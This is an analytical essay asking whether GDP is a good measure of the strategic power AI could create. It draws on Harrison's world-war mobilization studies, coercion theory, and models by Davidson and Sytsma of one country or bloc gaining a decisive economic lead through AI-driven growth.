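# Is GDP the Wrong Yardstick for the Strategic Power Created by AI?

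## What GDP measures and how output becomes force

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Economists usually use it to measure the size of an economy, and also to assess how much artificial intelligence (AI) matters to a country. One weakness of GDP as a measure of strategic power, a state's ability to get its way against other states, is that it does not distinguish output with military uses from other output. Suppose that AI adds $50 billion to GDP in each of two countries, through software that sells online advertising more effectively in the first and through factories that build drones in the second. GDP rises by the same amount in both, but only the second country can send its new output to an army.

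The advertising country can still tax the gain and buy drones abroad, or hire its advertising engineers to write guidance software. GDP remains a fair guide to power if such switches are quick and cheap, because the country can then turn income from any source into military force. If they are slow or costly, a government that watches only GDP will misjudge its rivals' power and its own.

### What the total includes

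A "final" good is one that its end user buys. The IMF's *Measuring GDP* uses bread as an example. The flour that a baker buys is an intermediate input, and statisticians leave it out of the total because the price of the loaf already covers it. They can calculate GDP by adding up what final buyers spend, the incomes that production generates, or the value added at each stage, which is a firm's sales minus what it paid for inputs. Most advertising is also an intermediate input. A shoe company buys it and includes the cost in the price of its shoes, whereas a drone that an army buys is a final good. But a dollar of value added counts the same in any industry, so the total does not distinguish advertising from drone production.

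The total also includes some things that nobody sells, such as defense and public education. It omits unpaid work, which suggests that it may also record free AI services poorly. It is "gross" because it does not deduct the wear on machines and buildings during the year.

Nominal GDP values output at current prices, so it rises when a government bids up the price of artillery shells, even if the government gets no more shells. To measure whether output has grown, statisticians remove the effect of price changes, and the result is real GDP.

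Comparing two countries also requires an exchange rate, and the choice can greatly change the result. Market rates are those at which currencies trade. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for differences in what the same money buys, since the same haircut costs more in New York than in Bishkek. For most emerging and developing countries, the IMF puts the ratio between the two rates at between 2 and 4, so an economy worth $1 trillion at market rates might be worth $3 trillion at PPP. Neither figure is quite right for military purposes. PPP is more accurate for soldiers' pay, food and locally made ammunition, while market rates are better for jet engines or computer chips that a country has to import. The OECD's *Nominal gross domestic product (GDP)* notes that comparisons over time at current prices and PPPs reflect changes in prices and PPPs as well as real growth.

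Revisions to GDP can be larger than any of these adjustments. Kitchen (2026) notes in *Methods of National Power Analysis* that Nigeria's measured GDP rose 89 percent overnight in 2014, when the country's statisticians updated the base of their estimates. Several well-known formulas for national power would have shown Nigeria's power almost doubling as a result.

### National accounts and war planning

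Economists built the American national accounts during the Great Depression and the Second World War, and what the government needed to know in those years shaped what the total includes. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2013) describes this history. At the Senate's request, a small team under Simon Kuznets produced the Commerce Department's first estimates of national income, published in 1934, which showed that income had fallen by more than half in the Depression. Kuznets considered national income an imperfect measure of economic welfare, and he doubted that all government spending benefits individuals directly. He saw some of it as an input to business, like a baker's flour.

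During the war, officials instead wanted to know how much the economy could produce for the armed forces on top of what households and firms were buying, and how far the extra demand would push up prices. Milton Gilbert, who ran Commerce's wartime estimates, used gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP but counts the output of a country's residents rather than the output within its borders. His tables showed spending by individuals, business and government side by side. In August 1942 the department completed its first quarterly GNP estimates at the request of the War Production Board, the agency that directed American industry.

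Gilbert treated all government purchases as final product, so accountants did not have to judge which were beneficial or necessary. Kuznets objected that any increase in public spending would then count as growth by definition, even if it left no one better off. GDP today follows Gilbert on defense, so a tank adds as much to the total as a tractor of the same price.

Assa (2015), in *Gross Domestic Power*, goes further and reads national accounts in general as "quantifications of state power", designed more around the motives of states than economic theory. The American case partly supports that reading, since the needs of war planners did influence what counted as output. But Gilbert valued GNP because it showed the structure of the economy, including how military and civilian needs competed for the same output. The planners wanted to know how much of that output the state could divert,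 which cannot be determined from a single GDP figure.

### Coercive capacity

Coercive capacity is the ability to make others comply by force or the threat of it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separated brute force from coercion in the narrow sense, which uses "the power to hurt" as "bargaining power." A state that wants a port can seize it if it is stronger than the defenders. Or it can threaten to bomb the owner's cities until the owner hands the port over. The threat works only if the owner would rather lose the port than be bombed, and believes that giving it up will prevent the bombing.

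How much output a state needs depends on whether it aims to defeat an enemy's forces or to hurt the enemy. When armies fight head-on, their strengths offset each other, so the side that can produce more has an edge. But the losses one side suffers do not reduce the losses it can inflict on the other. Schelling saw the power to hurt in the plastic bomb as well as in the nuclear arsenals of his day, and a poor country may be able to hurt a rich one badly even if its GDP is far smaller.

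Coercion in this narrow sense covers deterrence, a threat meant to stop an adversary from starting something, and compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something or stop what it is already doing. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) cites political scientist Alexander Downes's review of five empirical studies, which found that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Compellence does not always involve troops. In 1956 President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt their attack on Egypt, although Biddle notes that military power remains in the background in such cases.

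### Power as resources and power as outcomes

If strong states often fail to get their way, an analyst has to decide what "strong" means. RAND's *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a 2000 study for the US Army, distinguishes power as resources (what a state has), as strategies (how it uses those resources in a particular situation), and as outcomes (whether it gets what it wants). Outcomes are closer than resources to what people ordinarily mean by power, but analysts can count resources in advance and can observe outcomes only afterwards.

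The two measures give opposite results for the Vietnam War. The United States had a vastly larger economy and far more firepower than North Vietnam, and in the 1960s it tried to coerce the North. In Biddle's account, North Vietnam ended up coercing the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. Judged by outcomes, North Vietnam was therefore the more powerful state. Kitchen thinks this conclusion is wrong, and says few people would draw it, because power is a capacity that can exist even when it fails on a given occasion. He also rejects the opposite view, that soldiers and money are power in themselves. They provide a chance of prevailing, which varies with the opponent and the setting.

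Biddle holds that will and determination usually matter more than raw power in deciding a coercive contest. No refinement of GDP will measure an enemy's willingness to suffer. Economic measures can at best estimate the power a state is able to use.

Even for that narrower purpose, counting existing forces is not enough. RAND cites work by Frank Wayman, J. David Singer and Gary Goertz on disputes and wars between 1816 and 1976, in which the side that was militarily stronger on the eve of war won less than half the time. Poor strategy or weak commitment may explain some of this, but prewar strength also leaves out mobilization, the shift of people, factories and money from civilian to military use. RAND argues that in a long war between rough equals, the ability to mobilize matters at least as much as the army a country starts with.

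### Five steps from output to force

Conversion means the steps by which economic output becomes coercive capacity. RAND's framework runs from national resources, through the state's performance in turning them to its own ends, to military capability. Dividing that chain a little more finely gives five steps:

1. Total output, which is what GDP measures.
2. What the country can spare once it has fed its people, replaced worn-out equipment and kept order.
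3. What the state can take, through taxes, borrowing, conscription or orders to firms. A weak tax office or a hostile public reduces it.
4. What can be made into weapons or other means of coercion, such as tools for cyberattack. Money does not help if no plant can produce the shells.
5. How well the armed forces use what they get, which depends on training, supply and command.

The table compares two imaginary countries with equal GDP, with figures in billions of dollars. The last row discounts each country's forces for how poorly it uses them.

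| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Can be spared | 400 | 600 |
| Taken by the state | 100 | 300 |
| Made into means of coercion | 50 | 200 |
| Effective in use | 25 | 150 |

Country B ends up with six times the effective force of Country A because its advantages at each step multiply, though none is larger than two to one. B has 50% more output to spare than A. Its government takes half of that spare output, while A's takes a quarter. B's industry turns two-thirds of what the government takes into usable equipment, compared with half in A, and its forces get three-quarters of the value out of that equipment, compared with half in A.

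By the same arithmetic, GDP tracks a country's power exactly if every share in the chain stays fixed, since a 10 percent rise in GDP then brings a 10 percent rise in force. AI makes GDP a worse measure to the extent that it changes those shares. If AI in advertising raises Country A's GDP by $100 billion and leaves the shares unchanged, effective force rises from 25 to 27.5. If AI instead raises the share of the resources taken by the state that factories turn into equipment from half to three-quarters, effective force rises to 37.5, even if GDP stays the same.

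The table simplifies real economies. Heavy taxation can shrink the output the state is trying to tax. Military spending is a poor guide to military capability because, as Kitchen notes, cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise spending without adding capability, while weapons bought in earlier years do not appear in this year's budget. The last row is the most doubtful, since ships and cyber tools have no common unit, and the same drones may be worth a great deal against one enemy and very little against another. The table also leaves out time, and a country can lose a war before its factories have switched to military production.

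### Five views of what converts into power

Much of the argument over GDP is about which of these steps varies most between countries. Those who favor total output expect economic size to outweigh the other differences, and their best evidence is the world wars. They include the economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, who proposed GNP as the measure in 1960. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, emphasizes what a country can spare, and subtracts its liabilities from its assets to find its net resources. Advocates of physical production look at what industry can make. The political scientist Bruce Russett, for example, concluded in 1968 that fuel and electricity consumption was the best single indicator. Those who emphasize a narrow technical lead also look at what a country can make, but they care more about quality than quantity, because a small amount of output in a field that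 rivals have not mastered may produce weapons they cannot counter. Those who stress organization care most about how much the state can take and how well its forces use it. This approach goes back at least to the political economist Klaus Knorr, who in 1956 considered administrative competence and the motivation for war alongside economic capacity.

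## The case for GDP: why richer countries won the world wars

The two world wars are the best evidence that economic size decides who can coerce whom. The side with the larger economies won both wars, although Germany came close to victory in the early stages of each. In *Why the Rich Won* (2004), Mark Harrison, an economist at the University of Warwick, argues that victory went to the side that sent more soldiers and weapons to the front, and that a country's size and income per head before the war largely determined how many it could send. He uses income per head, which is GDP divided by population, to measure how developed an economy is.

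Harrison comes close to saying that a government could have ranked its rivals' wartime strength from peacetime statistics alone. In his view, war plans and preparations had little identifiable effect on what a country supplied to the front, and the best preparation was to be large and prosperous before the war.

### Men, weapons and output

Each figure in the table is the Allied total divided by the enemy total, so 2 means the Allies had twice as much. The GDP rows use output in 1913 and 1938, so they change over time only because countries joined a war, left it or fell under occupation.

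| Allied total divided by enemy total | World War I | World War II |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rifles | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Artillery and other guns | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Machine guns | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Aircraft | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Tanks and other armored vehicles | 89 | 4.3 |
| GDP, great powers only | 1.8 (1914), 2.5 (1918) | 0.7 (1938), 2.1 (1942) |
| GDP, with colonies and smaller allies | 2.9 (1914), 4.6 (1918) | 1.4 (1938), 1.1 (1942) |

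For World War II, Harrison measures soldiers in combatant-years (one person in uniform for one year) and counts only combat aircraft. The only weapon in which the Allies fell short was guns in World War I. The ratio for tanks in that war is as high as 89 because the Central Powers built only about 100, while the Allies built almost 9,000.

In 1938 Britain and France together produced less than Germany, Austria, Italy and Japan. The Allies gained their advantage of about two to one only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. To predict that advantage from GDP in 1938, an analyst would have needed to know who was going to fight whom. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) also tracks output during the war. By that measure, the ratio of Allied to Axis GDP among the great powers was 2.1 in 1942 and rose to 3.1 in 1944, when American GDP was nearly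 double its 1938 level.

The gap in weapons was wider than the gap in GDP. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, reproduces estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, who had headed the economics and planning division of the War Production Board. They value each country's munitions at American prices. In 1942 the United States, Canada, Britain and the Soviet Union produced $41.5 billion worth, and Germany and Japan $11.5 billion, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. (Goldsmith's figures leave out Italy, which made comparatively few weapons.)

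Part of the Allies' extra advantage came from how they divided military spending between munitions and pay. In 1942 the United States spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on military pay, while Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay. The Allies therefore gained at the fourth of the five steps from output to force, where resources become weapons, as well as from their larger total output. The extra advantage did not come from a heavier military burden, the share of GDP that goes to military spending. Germany put 64 percent of its national income into the war in 1942, and the United States 31 percent.

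### Why India added so little to Britain's strength

The two sides of World War II had almost equal GDP in 1942 if colonies and conquered territories are included. Harrison thinks this comparison is misleading, and Britain in 1914 shows why. Britain had 46 million people with an average income of nearly $5,000 a year, in 1990 prices. Its colonies, excluding self-governing Dominions such as Canada and Australia, had 380 million people, most of them Indians, with an average income below $700. The colonies had eight times Britain's population but produced roughly the same output.

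Britain's colonies added far less to its strength than the doubling that GDP would predict. Harrison gives three reasons: they lay hundreds or thousands of miles from the fighting, their governments and banks were too undeveloped to raise much tax, and their inhabitants needed most of what they produced to live. The trade that kept Britain in the war was with the United States and Canada, and India helped mainly by supporting British commerce.

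Broadberry and Harrison (2008), in *Economics of the World Wars*, call the level of development a "multiplier of size" because a rich country can put a larger fraction of its output to military use than a poor country with the same GDP. One reason they give is that where most adults grow food by hand, the state cannot move many of them into the army or factories, because those who remain cannot feed everyone.

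Before 1914 many observers expected the opposite. Russia could feed itself and would have even more food once it stopped exporting grain, while Britain depended on imports and would quickly starve. In practice, the Russian food supply broke down in the following way:

1. The army took young men and horses from the farms, and then needed food for them.
2. The country's few factories switched to weapons and uniforms, so they stopped making the cloth and metal goods that peasants bought.
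3. Peasants had sold grain mainly to pay for those goods. With little left to buy, they kept the grain and ate it.
4. Food prices in the towns soared. The government tried to save money by fixing low prices for the grain it bought, which gave peasants even less reason to sell.
5. What food the state could get went to the army first, and factory workers went hungry.

The country might still have had enough food in total, but the food was in the villages. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Germany had versions of the same problem. Germany's heavy industry was very productive, but a large part of its workforce was still on low-productivity farms, which the government had protected from foreign competition before the war. Britain and the United States paid their farmers more, and the farmers grew more. British farming had already shrunk to a small part of the economy, so Britain had spare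 land to bring back into use.

Rich countries also had better transport and administration. A state at war has to count people and goods, tax them and direct them, which takes railways, literate clerks, banks and telegraphs. Harrison's example is Britain in World War II, which had fewer people than Japan and relied heavily on imported food and fuel, but still mobilized fully without major breakdowns in food or power supplies. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of the wartime output of occupied France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe. France alone supplied as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, although Germany had invaded the east partly to secure food.

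Development may also explain why the Allies took so long to win World War I. Until 1917, much of their economic advantage consisted of Russian and colonial output, which they could not readily use. Counting only great powers, average income on the Allied side was 80 percent of the Central Powers' in 1914 and rose to 160 percent when the United States replaced Russia. Broadberry and Harrison cite the historian Niall Ferguson, who instead blames mismanagement for the delay, arguing that the Allies' economic advantage was so large that they should have won quickly.

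### How much income per head explains

Harrison tested the argument with regressions, which estimate how one quantity varies with others across a set of cases. He pooled the two wars where the data allowed. The last column below uses his coefficients to show the difference associated with twice the income per head.

| Outcome | Cases | Variables besides income per head | Variation explained | Twice the income per head goes with |
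|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real GDP, 1913–17 or 1938–42 | 20 | Which war | 60% | 23 percentage points more growth |
| Rise in government or military spending as a share of GDP, first full year of war | 14 | Which war, ocean distance, Soviet command economy | 82% | 19 points more |
| Men aged 15–49 mobilized, World War I | 19 | Distance from the front | 79% | 12.5 points more |
| Peak armed forces as a share of population, World War II | 17 | Ocean distance | 75% | 3.6 points more |

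The spending regression suggests how strong the multiplier could be. A European market economy in World War I with 100 million people and an income of $2,500 per head would have a GDP of $250 billion. The regression predicts that the state would shift about 8 percent of GDP, or $20 billion, to its own use in the first year of war. Doubling the population would raise GDP to $500 billion and the shift to about $39 billion. Doubling income per head instead would also raise GDP to $500 billion, but the predicted shift would be 27 percent of GDP, or $136 billion, which is three and a half times as much as with the doubled population.

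An estimate from 14 cases is too rough to support those exact amounts. Harrison's regressions test whether richer countries mobilize a larger share of what they have, and none includes total GDP as a variable. The evidence that economic size wins wars comes from comparing the coalitions, of which there were only two pairs.

The result for output is the weakest of the four. Income per head and a variable for which war it was together account for the 60 percent, since all economies did better in the second war. When Harrison also controls for distance from the fighting, income per head stops being statistically significant. The richest countries in the sample, such as the United States, Australia and New Zealand, were also the farthest away, so Harrison cannot separate the effect of being rich from the effect of being safe with 20 cases.

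Safety plausibly accounts for some of this pattern. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 countries over 150 years, found that output drops by close to 10 percent in a country where an average war takes place. The United States also entered World War II with much idle capacity from the Depression, which made rapid growth easier. Harrison left Italy out of the World War I sample because the accepted estimates show its output rising by at least a third, far more than its income would predict. He suspects the estimates are wrong, but including them would weaken the pattern.

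In the regressions for spending and soldiers, countries across an ocean mobilized less than their income would suggest, presumably because the threat was less urgent. For a given income, their spending rose by about 18 percentage points of GDP less than that of countries nearer the front. Income per head remains significant after Harrison controls for distance. The United States nevertheless lent its allies a further 5 percent of its GDP in World War I and gave a similar share as aid in World War II, so a distant country's GDP could still add to military force if a country closer to the front was willing to fight.

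A high rate of mobilization can also reflect a shrinking economy. In *«Правда и неправда» Марка Харрисона*, a Russian critique of Harrison's comparisons, Kazenkov, Popov and Ermakov (2018) look at government spending in each country's last year of World War I. It had reached about 54 percent of GDP in France, where output had fallen by 36 percent, and 50 percent in Germany, where output had fallen by 18 percent. In Britain and the United States, whose economies had grown, the shares were 35 and 17 percent. They conclude that lost output raised the share more than any difference between political systems did. Some of this effect is arithmetic, since the same spending is a larger share of a smaller economy. This affects Harrison's measure less because it covers only the first full year of fighting, when most economies had had less time to shrink.

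### The Soviet exception

The Soviet Union's survival in 1942 shows that income per head was not all that mattered. Its prewar income per head was about 40 percent of Germany's, and by 1942 the German invasion had reduced its GDP to $274 billion, compared with $417 billion for Germany. Yet that year the Soviet Union had 11.3 million people in uniform to Germany's 8.4 million, and it built about 24,000 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's roughly 6,000. Soviet military spending rose from 17 percent of output in 1940 to 61 percent in 1942.

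Harrison attributes this mainly to Stalin's collective farms. In World War I, Russian peasants fed themselves first and then their animals, leaving soldiers and workers to compete for the rest. Collectivization in the 1930s was a disaster for the peacetime economy, but it gave the state control of the harvest. During World War II, the army and war workers ate first, and peasants got what was left. Living standards fell roughly 40 percent below their prewar level, and millions died of hunger.

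The statistical result also depends on how the Soviet Union is treated. Harrison's spending regression includes a variable that applies only to the Soviet Union, which in effect removes the country from the test of whether income matters. Without that variable, a version of the regression explains 43 percent of the variation instead of 82 percent, and income per head is no longer significant. Removing the Soviet Union is reasonable because there is a good explanation for why it is an outlier. But this means the rule holds for market economies, and a government willing to use enough force on its own population may be an exception.

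Even then, the state's control had limits. The Soviet Union spent more on the military and built more weapons than expected for a country with its income, but it mobilized only about as many soldiers as expected, because its low-productivity economy needed so many workers to feed, clothe and arm them.

Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, uses a simple model to examine how close the USSR came to collapse. Each citizen chooses between working for the war effort and looking after himself, for example by stealing food or deserting. Citizens gain less from working for the war effort as defeat becomes more likely, and each person who stops makes defeat more likely. A country can therefore withstand some theft and desertion, but past a tipping point everyone else does better by joining in, and the war effort collapses.

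The United States was so much richer than Japan that it was never near such a point, but the Soviet Union probably was. In October 1941, with German troops near Moscow, crowds rioted and looted public property, and some collective farmers secretly agreed on how to divide the fields before the Germans arrived. Stalin made desertion less attractive by having military police shoot soldiers who retreated without orders. Hitler unintentionally helped him by offering Russians almost nothing for changing sides. American and British aid, worth about 5 percent of Soviet output in 1942 and 10 percent in each of the next two years, made loyalty somewhat more rewarding.

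The historian Richard Overy had objected that Harrison's economic explanation of the war left no room for moral, political, technical and organizational factors. Harrison largely accepts this point for the eastern front, writing that such factors decided the outcome where neither side had a decisive advantage in resources. This is a substantial concession for anyone who wants to use GDP to compare present-day rivals, because a good measure matters most when countries are similar in size.

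### When economic size had no time to matter

Germany defeated France in 1940 despite the Allies' larger economies. In 1938 Britain and France had a combined GDP of $470 billion, a quarter more than Germany and Austria, and their empires added hundreds of billions more. These resources could not save France once its army had collapsed. Germany could then draw on French output, so the defeat also shifted the economic balance that is said to have decided the war.

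Harrison argues that economics matters only after the attacker's plan for a short war has failed. Governments in Berlin, Vienna, Rome and Tokyo gambled that surprise and military skill would win before their enemies could convert larger economies into larger armies. Germany prepared by producing as many munitions, by value, between 1935 and 1939 as all its future adversaries combined. For Harrison, the gamble failed at the Battle of the Marne in 1914 and the Battle of Moscow in 1941. Military failures, more than economic weakness, ended the run of Axis victories and gave the richer side time to mobilize.

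After that, each war became a contest of attrition, in which the side that could replace its lost men and equipment faster gained ground. Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, models such a contest, which ends when one side either becomes unable to fight or quits. A version of the model with few parameters reproduces the broad pattern of destruction in the Pacific War.

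Attrition also made it easier for richer countries to survive mistakes. In 1917, half-finished munitions factories stood idle in Germany for lack of coal and workers. In 1942, American officers warned of plants without materials and tanks without guns. Much the same mistake contributed to economic collapse in Germany but did little harm to the United States. Harrison makes a similar argument about morale and leadership. Armies in both wars usually responded to defeat by fighting harder and correcting their errors, so differences in fighting spirit tended to narrow while the difference in resources grew.

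This explanation risks being circular, because its defenders can explain any defeat of the richer side by saying the war was too short for economics to count. The condition is useful only if someone can judge in advance whether the richer side will survive the opening attack. In 1940 that depended on things GDP does not measure, such as where the French army was positioned and how quickly German armor could move. Harrison acknowledges that the quality of the German and Japanese forces was nearly decisive between 1939 and 1941.

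### Whether wealth caused the victories

Competent government might also cause both wealth and victory, in which case GDP would predict victory without causing it. *Who Wins Wars?* (Federle, Rohner and Schularick, 2025) addresses this by studying changes in income that governments did not cause, using 742 disputes between states from 1977 to 2013. When the world price of oil or coffee rises, for example, countries that export it earn more regardless of how well they are governed.

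A windfall worth 10 percent of GDP raised a country's chance of winning rather than drawing by 3.2 percentage points. Only about half of such a windfall reached the government, and about a tenth went to the military. Libya's wars against Chad illustrate the mechanism. Libya did well while oil prices were high, but when prices fell in 1986, it could no longer pay cash for Soviet arms, and it lost the following year.

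These results support a causal role for money, including money from an industry with no military use of its own. They also lend some support to the view that a country can turn income from AI services into force by buying weapons. But only 1.4 percent of the disputes were full-scale wars, and while most oil exporters can find a foreign supplier willing to sell them arms, a great power fighting another great power may not be able to.

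Broadberry and Harrison limit their claim to the years from 1914 to 1945. The main combatants in both world wars eventually spent more than half of their national income on fighting. Before 1914, most people were too poor for a state to tax them so heavily. After 1945, nuclear weapons let a fairly small rich country, or a large poor one, acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars.

The regressions are also an uncertain guide to AI's effects because no country in them had an income above $7,000 per head in 1990 prices, and the United States had passed $20,000 by 1987. Between $1,000 and $6,000, growth moved people off farms and paid for railways, schools and tax offices, which made a country easier to mobilize. A country that is already rich has made most of those gains. If AI doubles its GDP, the share of output it can turn into military force will rise only if AI also frees workers,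 improves administration or expands the industries that supply an army.

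## Whether AI-driven growth alone could give one country dominance

A country that is bad at turning output into force can make up for it with a large enough economy. In the earlier example, Country A could match Country B's force if its economy grew to six times the size of B's, even if it became no more efficient. The strongest case for GDP as a measure of power from AI is that AI could open gaps that large or far larger. The leader would then need no special weapon to dominate, and how efficiently each country turns output into force would matter little.

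The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson examines whether a country could gain such an advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. He describes his conclusions as tentative.

### Growth that speeds up with size

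If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. An economy eight times as large as another will still be eight times as large after a century, whether both grow by 2 percent a year or by 20.

Davidson expects the growth rate to keep rising once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI, it could buy more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce more output to spend on chips and robots. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points to a rough historical precedent: growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output supported a larger population, so labor grew along with capital and technology. That link broke when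 richer families began having fewer children, and AI could restore it. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

A simple equation for this kind of growth is dY/dt = Y², where Y is output and t is time. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to Y, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − Y₀t) at time t. The table shows the case of a leader that starts 10 percent ahead.

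| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

The leader's output in the equation becomes infinite shortly after t = 0.9, so the equation can describe only the period before energy, materials or technology limit growth.

The follower stays the same amount of time behind the leader even as the gap in size grows. It reaches 110 at about t = 0.99, which is 0.09 after the leader, the same lag as at the start. If one unit of time is 20 years, the follower is always a little under two years behind, even when its economy is a small fraction of the leader's. The leader therefore has to do something decisive within that time or find a way to make its advantage last.

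### Trade, copying and space

The equation treats each economy as self-contained. Davidson argues that the relevant unit is the trading bloc, because countries trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world GDP before it can outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies together already have that much.

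Davidson thinks the United States could also achieve dominance alone. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so its share cannot rise eightfold. The comparison works only if the gain applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would rise from 1:3 to 8:3 and give the United States a 73 percent share.

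Even a country with most of the world's output cannot make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips without foreign help, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade cuts output to a third on both sides. Their shares of output stay the same, and the time they need to recover depends on how fast they then grow. Tripling output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but 11 days if it doubles every week. A leading country that could credibly threaten to break off trade might get a deal that kept it ahead without having to carry out the threat.

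Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Competitors can train their own models on the outputs of any AI sold online and take apart any robot they manage to buy. The leader's own firms would also want to sell abroad, because AI that does intellectual work is most valuable when it has workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of these are in other countries. American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there.

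To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that raise American GDP. Davidson points out that the ban would make the country poorer in the short run but increase its share of future world output. A government that judged its AI policy by GDP would therefore allow the sales and lose the lead, even if power depended only on economic size. He thinks the effort to keep the lead would most likely take the form of the United States and its allies extending their export controls on AI chips.

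Copying might be too slow to help followers that lack good AI. If the leader's AI invents new products at a hundred times human speed and foreign engineers study them at human speed, each copy will be obsolete before it is finished. But followers will copy faster if their own AI is only slightly worse, or if they can rent the leader's.

A bloc that outgrew the world would also set a worrying precedent for its own members. If 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop a faction from breaking away.

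Even a 90 percent share of world output might not last. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, its growth stops and the others catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could claim resources in space while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so controlling the solar system's resources would make the advantage permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world GDP could take more than 60 percent of those resources.

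Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but plausible. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which would mean over $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion and its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. He now finds faster doubling more plausible.

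### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

Davidson's equation has one feedback loop, from output to growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models several such loops and tests which could keep a leader ahead. A decisive economic advantage is an economic lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the following areas:

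- Technology: how much a unit of labor, human or AI, can produce.
- Deployment: how widely the economy uses AI.
- Hardware: the chips, data centers and energy available to run it.
- Capital: other machines and buildings.

The gaps in technology, capital and usable AI together determine the gap in income, meaning output per person. A leader with a smaller population than its rival would have a smaller advantage in total GDP than in income.

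After the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether its lead lasts:

- Yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- Yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

Negative values of a and d mean that the gaps tend to close as the follower copies and catches up. b measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and c measures how much better technology increases use. Even when a and d are both negative, the lead grows if b × c is larger than a × d. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, both gaps would close at 20 percent a year on their own, but b and c are both 0.9. The lead widens because b × c (0.81) is larger than a × d (0.04). In another, the gaps would close at 25 percent a year on their own and the feedback is weak (0.05 and 0.1), so the lead disappears.

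Sytsma calls this loop between learning and use a development flywheel. A lead can also grow through an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the improvement of AI, making *a* positive in the equations. The last route is a hardware moat, which forms when the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centers that let it use more AI, learn more and earn more.

The four cases in the model depend on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

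| | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Technology and deployment drive the lead, and income follows at once | Scarcity slows the leader unless extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same feedback drives the lead, but income follows later | The lead can still grow through a slower cycle of income, hardware and learning |

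Nobody knows the right values for most of these feedbacks. Sytsma therefore used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. Every value within an input's chosen range was equally likely. The 4,000 runs each covered 20 years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow capital.

In 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of capital, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. In the remaining runs, the gap also widened, but so slowly that the leader was on average only 30 percent richer after 20 years.

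The headline result depends mostly on how often the simulation assumes that AI progress feeds on itself, so these percentages are not estimates of how likely dominance is. Sytsma drew values of *a* from between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assume an intelligence explosion from the outset. Of these, 1,942 (78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5 percent) reached it, 80 of them through the hardware moat. The top of the range for *a* is also partly guesswork. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research could make software progress four times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

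Sytsma then tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits where the leader can sell its AI. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
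| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

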